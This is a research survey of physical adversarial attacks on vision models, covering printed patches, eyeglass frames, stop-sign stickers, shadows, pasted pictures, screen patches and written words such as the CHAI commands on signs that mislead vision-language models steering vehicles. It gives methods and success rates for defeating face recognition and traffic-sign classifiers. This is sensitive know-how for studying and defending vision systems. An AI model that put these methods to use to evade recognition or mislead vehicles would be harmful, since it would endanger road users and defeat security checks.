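Brown and colleagues computed one patch against five ImageNet classifiers (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19) and averaged its success over all five. They also computed patches against single models. For a black-box test, they computed a patch on four of the models and tried it on the fifth. All these patches did far better than the control picture of a real toaster when pasted at random places in the 400 test images.

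The test on the held-out model is less strict than it sounds. VGG16 and VGG19 are two versions of the same design, so if either was the held-out model, the patch had been trained on a very similar one. All five models are convolutional networks from 2014 to 2016, so the results don't show how well the patch would work against current classifiers.

In the best-known result, VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, it labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. These figures are the model's confidence in two single photographs, not success rates. VGG16 was also one of the five models used to compute the sticker.

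The only test of a printed sticker on an unfamiliar model used a phone app, and the sticker performed poorly. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not optimised it for printing. They also advise keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright, so it tolerated only limited rotation.

### Smooth patterns and printable colours

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues had already worked on the printing problem for face recognition in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). They first let a computer alter every pixel of a face, and an average change of 1.7 on the scale from 0 to 255 was enough to fool the network. But printing and scanning a pattern changed its colours by an average of 22.9, more than 13 times as much. They therefore confined the attack to a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, and allowed large colour changes there. To make the frames work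 in more than one picture, they computed the pattern using a set of photographs of the wearer and moved the frames slightly at each step.

They also added two penalties to the attacker's loss. The first is total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

```
TV(r) = sum over all pixels of  √( (r[i,j] − r[i+1,j])²  +  (r[i,j] − r[i,j+1])² )
```

Take two grids of 4 by 4 pixels, each with eight black pixels (0) and eight white ones (1):

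```
 chequerboard        two halves

  0  1  0  1         0  0  1  1
  1  0  1  0         0  0  1  1
  0  1  0  1         0  0  1  1
  1  0  1  0         0  0  1  1

  TV = 18.7          TV = 4
```

When one camera pixel covers a block of four printed squares, a black-and-white chequerboard blurs to grey, but a pattern with one black half and one white half stays black and white. A penalty on total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, therefore favours patterns that a camera can still record. Natural images also tend to have smooth areas of colour, so Sharif and colleagues expected smoother eyeglass frames to look less suspicious.

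The second penalty is the non-printability score. For each pixel, it multiplies together the distances between the pixel's colour and every colour on a list of printable ones, then adds up the results for all pixels. Suppose a printer could only produce three greys: 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Then

```
pixel 0.5:   0.4 × 0.0 × 0.4  =  0
pixel 0.7:   0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2  =  0.024
pixel 1.0:   0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1  =  0.045
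```

The product is zero if a pixel exactly matches any printable colour, so the pixel has to be close to only one of them. Sharif's team got its list of printable colours by printing a palette and photographing it. Printers also get the colours within their range slightly wrong, so the team recorded how each requested colour came out. To print a particular colour, it then requested the one whose printed result was closest.

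Athalye and colleagues instead treated colour error in printing as one more random transformation and computed a pattern that worked despite it. This suits a printer like theirs, whose errors varied from one print to the next, better than a fixed correction table, which relies on the errors staying the same.

Three members of Sharif's team wore the printed frames and avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of photographs by two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. One wearer needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to avoid recognition by the 10-person network. Success at impersonating a chosen person varied much more. Across six pairings of wearer and target, impersonation worked in every photograph for two pairings, in about 88% for another two, and in about 16% for the last two.

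The eyeglass wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression. Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, object that this setup leaves out changes in lighting and expression. They also cite a later test in which the eyeglass attack failed against a face recogniser trained on many more people.

Their own attack uses a sticker on the forehead. A small neural network, trained on a colour palette and a photograph of its print, predicts how each colour will look to the camera. They also question whether every simulated condition should count equally from the start, so their method gives each one a weight of 1 − loss/λ and gradually raises λ. With λ at 0.5, an easy condition with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.8, and a hard one with a loss of 0.4 gets 0.2. With λ at 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.6.

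This is nearly the reverse of Brown's objective, where the views in which the patch fails have the most influence. Zheng and colleagues argue that fitting all conditions at once makes the optimisation harder and can produce a worse sticker. They report better results than earlier attacks on face recognition. But their loss measures the similarity between two faces rather than the probability of a class, so the advantage may not carry over to stickers like the toaster.

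### Stickers on a stop sign

The stop-sign stickers made by Evtimov's group combine most of these ideas. The group calls its method Robust Physical Perturbations, and Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, set it out as one objective:

```
choose δ to minimise
     λ × size(M·δ)  +  NPS  +  average over i of  loss( x_i + T_i(M·δ), target )
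```

M is the mask that marks where stickers may go on the sign, δ is the colour change, and NPS is the non-printability score. Each x_i is a picture of the sign, and the alignment function T_i fits the pattern to the sign in that picture. If the sign in picture i is half as large and leans by ten degrees, T_i shrinks and tilts the pattern to match. Without T_i, the pattern would stay in the same place in every picture, even when the sign moved.

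The pictures x_i include real photographs taken at various distances, at various angles and in different lighting, as well as copies with synthetic changes to cropping, brightness and geometry. Eykholt and colleagues wanted real photographs because simulations may miss physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that taking and preparing many photographs for each attack takes a lot of work, and that it isn't clear how to extend the approach to solid objects. Both methods worked, but they were tested on such different objects that the results don't show which is better.

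The mask's position mattered, so the group chose it in two rounds. In the first, the mask covered the whole sign, and a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes pushed most of the changes to zero. The remaining changes showed where the classifier was most vulnerable. In the second, the group put graffiti-like masks on those areas and recomputed the pattern.

The researchers altered signs so that the classifier would label them as speed-limit signs. In the laboratory tests, they photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres away. They also filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it from about 75 metres away at up to 32 km/h, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame.

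| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Target label, laboratory images | Target label, drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers, abstract | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti words | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers, abstract | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

LISA-CNN recognised the unaltered sign in every test. The rates depend only on which label ranked first, and some margins were small. From 1.5 metres at an angle of 45 degrees, LISA-CNN classified the sign with the abstract stickers as "speed limit 45" with a confidence of 0.37, against 0.31 for "stop".

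The graffiti stickers worked in every test at 4.5 metres or more, and all five of their failures occurred within about 3 metres. Lu and colleagues had found that distance weakened patterns computed for a single view, but it did not weaken these attacks in the same way.

The main reservation is that the researchers had trained the classifiers themselves and so knew them completely. LISA-CNN is a small network with three convolutional layers that distinguishes 17 kinds of American road sign. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones. The researchers also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it as it had when they computed the stickers. With partly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, and any wrong label in 90% and 100% respectively.

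The researchers also tested stickers on Inception v3, a network they had not trained. It labelled a microwave oven with a single sticker on it "phone" in 9 of 10 photographs. It labelled a coffee mug with a sticker on it "cash machine" in 10 of 14 photographs and gave a wrong label in all 14. But the researchers still had white-box access to the network, and they left black-box attacks as an open question. Later field tests used more realistic conditions.

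### Making the pattern look ordinary

Without a constraint on the patch's appearance, the computation usually produces a garish pattern that people notice. The simplest way to disguise the patch is to choose an innocuous picture and keep every pixel of the patch within a distance ε of that picture, the same limit used for faint perturbations but applied only to the patch. Brown and colleagues describe this constraint, but their experiment used a softer version that penalised the patch's distance from a tie-dye pattern. They also shaped the patch like a peace sign. They report that the disguised patch kept much of its power to fool the classifier.

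*Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* keeps the patch close to a piece of a real image and makes its colours change gradually so that it prints well. *DAP* (2023), which attacks detectors, penalises differences between the patch and a chosen picture while simulating creases in a T-shirt.

Another approach is to search only among pictures that already look natural. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones. After enough training, the generator turns most such lists into plausible pictures.

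PS-GAN (Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses this set-up to turn an existing patch into an adversarial one. According to Guesmi and colleagues, it also uses a map of the classifier's attention to choose where to place the patch. *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020) reports that people flagged PS-GAN patches almost as often as Brown's, so the disguise had limited success.

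Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues also adopted generators, and in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019) they report that the generated eyeglass frames were more robust and less conspicuous than previous ones.

In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues (2022) point out that a PS-GAN patch is untargeted, has to be made anew for each image and may cover the main object. To make a natural-looking patch without these limits, they trained a GAN on 945 flower pictures from the web, then left it unchanged. Their attack uses the GAN to turn a list of 128 random numbers into a flower, pastes the flower into a batch of images and runs the classifier. It then computes the gradient with respect to the 128 numbers, rather than the pixels, and uses it to adjust those numbers. If the flower doesn't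 become effective enough, the search restarts with a new list.

Four flowers found with only 100 images produced their target labels on 94% to 95% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, each on the network it was made for. Moving one of them to nine different positions kept its success rate between 92% and 97%. A random ordinary flower covering about a fifth of the picture raised the share of wrong labels on 1,000 images only from 21% to 30%, so neither covering part of the image nor a bias towards flowers can explain the attack.

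### What the disguise costs

The flower patches covered 10% to 20% of the image, and their success rates were high only above about 10%. When Doan and colleagues dropped the requirement to look natural and let the attack change the generator as well, patches covering 2% of the image produced the target label in 98% of cases, averaged over the 14 targets from *LaVAN*. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, shrinking a square patch from 10% to 2% of the area reduces its width from 71 pixels to 32.

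How much a disguise weakens a patch also depends on the method. In Doan's comparison on VGG16, flowers above the 10% threshold did about as well as Brown's undisguised patch and much better than the tie-dye version. This result qualifies Brown's claim about how much power the disguise preserves. A generator may give the attacker more freedom than a single fixed picture, because the attacker can use any convincing flower.

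*DAP* argues the opposite, that a GAN restricts the search too much. A GAN's most realistic pictures come from input lists of numbers close to zero, so attackers limit how far the list may stray from zero. Under attack, a detector's mean average precision was 52.8 with a tight limit, 47.6 with a medium one and 49.7 with a loose one, where a lower score means a stronger attack. Adding rotation, noise and creases to the simulation raised these scores by 2 to 4.5 points. The results are modest support for a trade-off between realism and strength, because the differences between limits are small, the loosest limit did not give the strongest attack, and the test used a detector rather than a classifier.

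### Other models and other scenes

A patch that survives printing may still fail on a different network. To address this, Brown computed the patch on several models at once. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World: A Survey* (2023) describes another approach, which is to attack features that the substitute model probably shares with others, using tools that show which parts of an image influence the model's output.

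Doan and colleagues tested transfer between networks only for untargeted attacks. Flower patches made for WideResNet50, a fairly accurate network, fooled other networks more than 60% of the time. A patch made for the weaker SqueezeNet fooled SqueezeNet 99% of the time but WideResNet50 only 36% of the time. Random flowers caused 25% to 30% of images to be mislabeled, so the SqueezeNet patch may have been little more effective on WideResNet50 than an ordinary flower.

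*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) proposes a conditional GAN, a generator that takes additional information as input, to make patches that suit their surroundings. It argues that earlier generators produce patches that are hard to adapt to complex scenes because they work from little more than random numbers or a class label. Fitting a patch to its scene could help with a problem that Doan and colleagues acknowledge, that a natural-looking flower can still look out of place. But such a patch is presumably less convenient than Brown's sticker, which an attacker could print without knowing where it would end up.

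## Can an ordinary sticker, a written word or a turned object be enough?

A computed pattern has to work after being printed and photographed, and it often looks odd to people. An attacker can avoid both problems by using an ordinary sticker and computing only where to put it. Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) did this against face recognition in *Adversarial Sticker*, using real stickers of the kind people sometimes wear on their faces. They call this a Meaningful Adversarial Sticker because it shows an ordinary picture instead of a computed pattern.

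The attacker has to find only the sticker's position and angle. The sticker may not cover the eyes or mouth, because face recognition systems often look for blinking or mouth movements to check that a live person is in front of the camera. In *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020) instead compute each sticker's texture and shape, using white-box access, after choosing from five places on the face, such as the bridge of the nose.

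### Searching for a position

Wei and colleagues assume black-box access. An attacker could still estimate a gradient by comparing the model's outputs for two nearby sticker positions. But the permitted positions have gaps around the eyes and mouth, where the score can jump, and nobody knows how smoothly it varies elsewhere. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for a method that needs no gradient.

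They first tested FaceNet, a widely used face recogniser, by trying one sticker at every permitted position on 2,000 photographs, 1,000 each from the public face collections LFW and CelebA. For some faces, no position fooled the model. Among the rest, the successful positions formed clusters in 96.5% of cases in LFW and 97.8% in CelebA. Roughly 60% of the attackable faces had a single cluster and 37% had several. As the sticker moved away from the best position, the probability of the true identity rose and that of the wrong one fell.

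The clusters probably exist because a sticker that moves by one pixel still covers nearly the same part of the face. They make the attack more practical, since nobody can place a real sticker with pixel accuracy.

The search imitates evolution:

1. Start with a set of random candidates, each a position and an angle.
2. Create new candidates. Some are mixtures, made by taking the best candidate and adding half the difference between two others. If the best angle is 40 degrees and the others are 70 and 30, the new angle is 60. The rest come from the immediate neighbourhood of the best candidates, which exploits the clusters.
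3. Query the model about each new candidate, and keep it if it does better than the one it would replace.
4. Repeat until the model returns a wrong identity or the search reaches its limit.

At first, the goal of the search is only to lower the probability of the true identity. Once another identity comes close, the goal is also to raise that identity's probability. The table shows how much these ideas helped with one sticker on the LFW photographs, when any wrong identity counted as a success.

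| Search on FaceNet | Faces fooled | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evolutionary search | 29.0% | 1,107 |
| With the neighbourhood step | 54.8% | 871 |
| With the neighbourhood step and the change of goal | 76.3% | 478 |
| Every permitted position at 30 angles | 79.5% | 11,640 |

The full search fooled the model on almost as many faces as the exhaustive search, using about a twenty-fourth of the queries. In the last row, about one face in five had no position where this sticker worked.

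### What the fooling rates count

Across three stickers, three models and both photo collections, the search found a position that caused a misidentification for 42.7% to 81.8% of faces. It found one that produced a chosen identity for 29.5% to 51.1%. However, the "chosen" identity was always the one the model already ranked second for that face, presumably the easiest target, so these rates don't show that an attacker could pass for a person of their choice.

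An attack on a face counts as successful if the search finds even one sticker position that fools the classifier. These rates are therefore worst cases, and a sticker placed without any search could be far less harmful.

Wei and colleagues also compared their ordinary sticker with two accessories with computed patterns, the eyeglass frames of Sharif's group and a printed sticker worn on a hat. On FaceNet, the ordinary sticker fooled the model on 76.3% of faces, the frames on 21.2% and the hat sticker on 28.9%. This comparison favours the ordinary sticker, because the researchers used hundreds of queries to the model under attack to choose its position, but computed the accessories on other models and tested them without such feedback. Against a commercial face recognition service, the ordinary stickers produced a wrong identity for at most 46.2% of faces.

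In all these tests, the sticker was pasted into image files. For the physical tests, volunteers wore a real sticker at the computed position and turned their heads in front of a camera. The success rate was the share of video frames in which the model misidentified the wearer. Across nine people and three models, it ranged from 82.29% to 98.46%, with the highest rate coming from one person tested on FaceNet.

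Even the lowest of these 27 physical rates is above the highest digital rate, which would be strange if the volunteers were a random sample. The paper says only that the table covers "some subjects", but most likely the search had already found a working position for each of them. If so, the 98.46% measures how well a working sticker keeps working when the wearer turns their head, and is weak evidence of how many people could use one.

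The physical results also depended on simulating the shape of the face. The method fits a three-dimensional model to the photograph, then bends and tilts the digital sticker to follow the cheek or forehead. When the researchers computed positions for a flat sticker instead, the rates fell to 33–60% of frames.

Stickers with colourful patterns or facial features usually caused more errors than others. Training the models on attacked images lowered the fooling rate by 16 to 19 percentage points when the attacker used the same sticker as in training, but by only 2 to 3 points with a different sticker.

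The method also worked on the YOLO detector, which missed or mislabelled Chinese traffic signs in 83.5% of 1,000 digital test images when a sticker was on or near the sign. The physical evidence for signs is much more limited and consists of photographs of two signs from one and three metres away.

### Turning and shifting the picture

An attacker may not need a sticker at all. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested what happens when a computer merely rotates a picture and shifts it sideways or up and down. Measured from the centre of the picture, a pixel at (u, v) moves to

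```
u' = u × cos θ  −  v × sin θ  +  shift in u
v' = u × sin θ  +  v × cos θ  +  shift in v
```

Here θ is the angle. A turn of 30 degrees moves a pixel 100 places to the right of the centre to about (87, 50), and a shift of 24 pixels to the right then moves it to (111, 50). People still recognise the picture, but almost every pixel value has changed, often by a lot, so the change is very large when measured by the norms used for faint perturbations.

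The researchers rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They compared a single random change with the worst of ten random changes and the worst of 775 combinations on a regular grid. They also tried 200 steps of gradient search. The figures are the accuracy of ordinary classifiers. The first row is for MNIST handwritten digits.

| Pictures | Unchanged | One random change | Gradient search | Worst of ten | Worst of 775 |
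|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On ImageNet, a random change lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and the worst change lowered it by about 45. The random figure is a better estimate of the effect of an accidental change, such as a picture hung crooked, while the worst-case figure is a better estimate of what an attacker could achieve with 775 tries.

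Some pictures are much more vulnerable than others. One random change made the network fail on about 16.5% of the ImageNet pictures it would otherwise have classified correctly. If every picture ran this same risk each time, ten random changes would cause at least one failure for about 84% of them, but they did so for only 37%. Engstrom and colleagues likewise found that most pictures are misclassified after few of the possible rotations and shifts, while a sizeable minority are misclassified after a fifth or more of them.

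Gradient search did no better than one random change on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The loss has a gradient with respect to the angle and the shift, but it rises and falls many times over the permitted range, so the search gets stuck on a low peak. The harmful angles for a picture are often scattered among harmless ones. The obstacle in the sticker search was different because the permitted positions had gaps, although the successful ones clustered.

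The researchers tested whether the classifier fails because part of the picture falls outside the frame. They put a black border around every picture so that nothing was lost, and trained a new network on the bordered pictures. Its accuracy on ImageNet still dropped from 73.6% to 15.4% in the worst case.

Training with random rotations and shifts raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and accuracy on unchanged pictures fell by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random changes to each picture raised worst-case accuracy to 52.8% with no loss on unchanged pictures. Adding a majority vote over several randomly moved copies of the input brought it to 56%. Training against faint perturbations gave no such protection, and on handwritten digits it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%.

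### Objects in unusual poses

Rotating a picture file imitates a camera tilting sideways. A real object can also turn away from the camera or fall over, exposing surfaces the original picture doesn't show. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied this with detailed computer models of 30 objects, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. The classifier Inception v3 labelled 83% of the computer-generated pictures correctly when they showed ordinary views, but its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09% in random poses.

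This figure needs careful interpretation because the random poses varied the object's distance and position in the frame as well as its angle, and many made it much smaller than in the ordinary views. A person might also fail to recognise some of these pictures, and Alcorn and colleagues call assigning a class to every possible pose an ill-posed task. But they also found real photographs that the classifier got wrong, such as one of an overturned bus.

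Their sensitivity test looked for the smallest change that caused an error. They took poses that the classifier had labelled correctly and changed one value at a time. Typically, a turn of 8 to 10 degrees was enough. These are the smallest harmful changes among 100 random ones, so an 8-degree turn does not necessarily cause an error. The starting poses were also random, and some may already have been close to failing.

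An attacker could also aim for a particular wrong label. For each object, the researchers searched for poses that would produce each of its 50 most frequent wrong labels. Random search succeeded in 78% of attempts. Gradients helped when the search started from a good pose. Starting from the best random pose and following a gradient estimated from tiny changes to it raised the success rate to 92%.

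Most of the poses that Inception v3 got wrong with high confidence also fooled other networks. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of them, but it also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses, so the harmful poses could hardly have raised its error rate. YOLO failed on 75.5%, which is more informative about detectors, although there is no matching figure for random poses.

Retraining AlexNet on unusual poses cut its error rate on the 30 objects it was trained on from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven objects it had not seen in training, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned what the 30 objects look like from other sides, and little of that carried over to other objects of the same class.

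Some newer models do better. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models 147 pictures of 51 objects, with two possible labels for each picture. People with unlimited time chose the correct label for 98.9% of the rotated objects. The best of five pure vision networks scored 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Among vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, while GPT-4 and Claude models of the time did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

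Another network, EfficientNet, had already misclassified almost half the rotated pictures, so the test was harder for networks than a random sample would be. On the other half, the best vision network scored 82% and people nearly 100%. EfficientNet failed on only 14.5% of random rotations, while Inception failed on about 97% of random poses. Much of that gap could come from the test, since EfficientNet's pictures did not vary the object's distance, but EfficientNet is also newer and larger, and was trained on far more images. Inception's result, from 2018, is a poor guide to how often a current model misclassifies a turned object.

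### Cast shadows

A shadow changes an object's appearance without anyone touching it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, attacked traffic-sign classifiers of the same two designs that Eykholt's group had used for its stickers. They simulated a shadow as a triangle on the sign and darkened everything inside it. In the patch equation, p is then a darker copy of x:

```
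lightness in the shadow  =  k × original lightness
```

In 400 photographs of real shadows, k, the fraction of lightness that remains in shadow, averaged 0.43, so a spot with a lightness of 70 would drop to about 30. The shadows barely changed the colours. The attack uses only the classifier's scores to search for the triangle's three corners, with a method modelled on flocks of birds. Many candidate triangles move at once, each towards both the best position it has found and the best position any of them has found.

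With k at 0.43, the search found a harmful shadow for 98.2% of the American signs in the test set and 90.5% of the German ones. These are again worst-case rates, and the researchers had removed pictures that were already dark. With a much fainter shadow (k = 0.70), the rates fell to 72.7% and 66.7%.

Outdoors, the researchers used cardboard to cast a shadow on a speed limit 25 sign and filmed the sign while approaching it. The classifier mislabelled all 220 frames and classified 95.9% of them as "speed limit 35". A vote over many frames would not have corrected such a consistent error. They repeated the test with a torch and four signs in a dark stairwell, and the classifier mislabelled 95% to 100% of the frames.

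These tests cover five set-ups. The researchers also drew a box around the sign by hand in every outdoor frame, so the classifier received a cropped sign. A real system would have to find the sign first.

The attack also has practical limits. It needs one strong light source, and the attacker can't reliably choose which wrong label the classifier gives, probably because a shadow can only darken. The shadow also shifts as the sun moves, so the attack works only for a limited time. In a simulation with eight German speed-limit signs, a shadow from fixed cardboard fooled the classifier for between dozens of seconds and several minutes.

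The researchers then retrained the classifiers with a random shadow on every training picture. The success rate of shadows found by search dropped from about 98% to 59% on American signs and from 90% to 74% on German ones, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. This defence is incomplete, but it is simple to apply because random shadows are easy to generate.

*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes earlier attacks on traffic signs that used leaves and others that used sunlight or torches, and *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) proposes using snowballs.

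### Ordinary pictures pasted into a scene

The Meaningful Adversarial Sticker keeps the picture fixed and searches for the best position. Another approach is to vary the position at random and search for a natural picture that works almost anywhere. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, found an example while studying why the network ResNet-50 confuses bees with flies. They noticed coloured circles in the patches they had computed to make it label bees as flies, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network had given "bee" a probability of 55% before the change, and gave "fly" 97% after it.

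An ordinary picture of the target usually doesn't work as a patch. When Casper and colleagues pasted in photographs of randomly chosen target classes, the average probability of the target was only 0.0024. The real toaster in the experiment by Brown's group also had a weak effect.

In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) later automated the search for pictures like the traffic light. They first compute ten artificial patches for a pair of classes, such as "envelope" and "carton". They run these patches through the network and record the features it computes just before it assigns class scores. They do the same with about 265,000 natural pictures and pick the 300 whose features most resemble those of the artificial patches. They leave out any picture that the network associates with the target class. Finally,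 they paste each remaining picture at random places in 50 photographs and keep the ten that raise the target's probability most.

They tried this on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse. Of the 50,000 pictures they kept, 3,451 (6.9%) produced the target label in at least half of the photographs. As a control, they cut pieces from photographs of the target class and kept the best in the same proportion. Of these pieces, 10.4% met the same threshold, so the unrelated pictures were somewhat less effective.

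The control did far better here than the ordinary target photographs had in 2021, probably because the classes in each pair were similar and the researchers kept only the best few per cent of the pieces they tried. A pasted picture of the target has little effect on average, but a selected one can be effective if the classes are similar.

The method mostly failed between unrelated classes. The researchers looked for pictures that would make the classifier mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, such as a sweatshirt for a fire engine. Only one picture in 1,000 worked on at least half of the photographs, although 54% worked on at least one. The artificial patches usually worked on more than half. Computed textures like these are therefore still much more reliable than ordinary pictures for causing errors between unrelated classes.

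The pictures that fooled the network show what it has learned to associate. Adding a cat made it label envelopes as cartons, and adding a young child made it label a bicycle for two as a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute such errors to biases in the training data. Presumably, many training photographs of tricycles included children.

### Written words

A word on a piece of paper can also mislead a model, but only if the model has learned to read. A model trained on pictures with captions is more likely to learn this than a classifier trained only on photographs and a fixed list of classes, because captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name on a shop front.

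The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, another turns a text into a list of the same length, and training makes the two lists similar when the picture and text belong together. To use CLIP as a classifier, one compares a picture with several captions, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod", and picks the most similar caption. Ollikka and colleagues used SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, this way when they tested unusual poses.

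Small changes in similarity are enough to change the label. CLIP multiplies each similarity by about 100 before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose a picture of an apple has a similarity of 0.27 to the apple caption and 0.24 to the iPod caption. If a note with the word "iPod" raises the second value to 0.29, the result is

```
without the note:   27 against 24     apple  95%,   iPod   5%
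with the note:      27 against 29     apple  12%,   iPod  88%
```

The apple is as visible as before and its similarity hasn't changed. The written word has simply added evidence for the other caption.

In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI put a handwritten note reading "iPod" on a real apple, and CLIP labelled the apple "iPod" with a probability of 99.7%. They called this a typographic attack. The attacker needs no gradients, queries or special printing, and only has to guess which word to write. The 99.7% is the model's confidence for one photograph, though, and it depends on which captions the model has to choose from.

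Later attacks plan the text more carefully. *SceneTAP* (2024) targets vision-language models that answer questions about a picture. It uses a language model to choose misleading text and a place where the text would look natural. *CHAI* (2025) puts commands on signs to mislead models that steer drones and vehicles, and its tests included a real robotic vehicle. A model may follow such a command as an instruction, rather than treat it as a clue to what the object is, like the note on the apple. Both methods choose their wording deliberately, so their results don't show what effect a stray word in the street would have. Removing a model's ability to read would stop such attacks, but a vehicle has to read genuine signs.

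## What do changes over time add?

A camera on a car records dozens of frames a second, and a classifier may have to label each one. Its labels can change from frame to frame even when nobody interferes. An attacker can also change a patch while the camera records. Some models take a series of frames as input, so an attacker can spread one change over many frames.

### Failures without an attacker

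Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, tested whether a classifier that labels one video frame correctly also gets the neighbouring frames right. They took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, plus up to ten frames on each side of it (about 0.3 seconds each way). Four people compared the neighbouring frames with the chosen one and discarded any that had a wrong label or showed significant movement, blur or a change of background, which left 81% of them.

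The measure is strict because a classifier passes a video only if it labels every similar frame correctly, and a typical video has about 20 such frames. The videos came from two public collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB.

| Classifier | Videos | Correct on the chosen frame | Correct on all similar frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on photographs | ImageNet-Vid | 67.5% | 52.5% |
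| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames | ImageNet-Vid | 84.8% | 70.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on photographs | YouTube-BB | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames | YouTube-BB | 92.9% | 84.7% |

Across 45 classifiers, the median drop in accuracy was 16 percentage points on ImageNet-Vid and 10 on YouTube-BB. In the second row of the table, about one in six of the videos whose chosen frame the network labelled correctly also had a near-identical frame that it got wrong.

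Training with noise, blur or JPEG compression did not reduce the drop in accuracy, which suggests that blemishes from video compression do not explain it. Visible movement also explains little of it, because skipping the human review made the drop only 1 to 2 points larger. A network trained against faint perturbations had a somewhat smaller drop, 12.4 points on ImageNet-Vid, but it was also less accurate to begin with (54.3%).

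The drop occurs partly because the classifier has many chances to fail. Shankar and colleagues cite an earlier test with a less strict measure, in which the best classifiers lost only about 3% accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away.

If a classifier mislabels a few frames in a video of a patched object, it might have mislabelled them without the patch too, so a test of the patch must include matching footage of the unaltered object.

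### Patches on screens

A printed patch has to work at every distance and angle, so its pattern is usually a compromise. A screen can change its pattern as the camera moves. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), Hoory, Shapira and colleagues fixed flat screens to a parked car in an underground car park and filmed the car while moving around it. They had computed a separate set of patches for each range of viewing angles, and switched between the sets by hand. A real attacker would need a sensor to locate the camera.

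The researchers attacked the detector YOLOv2 and counted a frame as a success if no box in it had the label "car". They tried three versions of the attack. One lowers the detector's score for the presence of any object, another lowers its score for "car", and the third lowers the product of the two scores.

| Score lowered | Back of car, no switch | Back of car, one switch | Side of car, no switch | Side of car, one switch |
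|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any object | 28.5% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "Car" | 62.4% | 81% | 9.5% | 5% |
| Product of both | 74% | 67.6% | 90% | 12% |

Switching raised the best success rate from 74% to 81% from behind but reduced it from 90% to 12% from the side. The paper's headline figure of 90% therefore comes from a patch that never changed. Using three or four sets of patches from behind did worse than using two, perhaps because each set then had fewer training pictures. Adding a second screen helped more than switching did, raising the success rate from 43.4% to 74% with one unchanging patch per screen.

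In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) put the screen on a small robot car instead of on the object under attack. A second robot car with a camera approached the same junction, and they tried to make its detector, a version of YOLOv5, classify another kind of sign as a stop sign. They computed three patches for different distances between the camera, the screen and the sign. They compared these with one unchanging patch on the screen and with a printed patch, using about 1,000 frames for each sign.

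| Real sign | Changing patch on screen | Fixed patch on screen | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% |
| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% |

Changing the patch added between 3 and 10 percentage points to the success rate. The gap between screen and printed patches is much larger, but it may come from how the researchers prepared them. For the screen, they trained a small network to predict how displayed colours would look to the camera. Without this network, the success rate on a real screen was zero. For the printed patch, they used only the non-printability score.

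### Does adapting to distance pay off?

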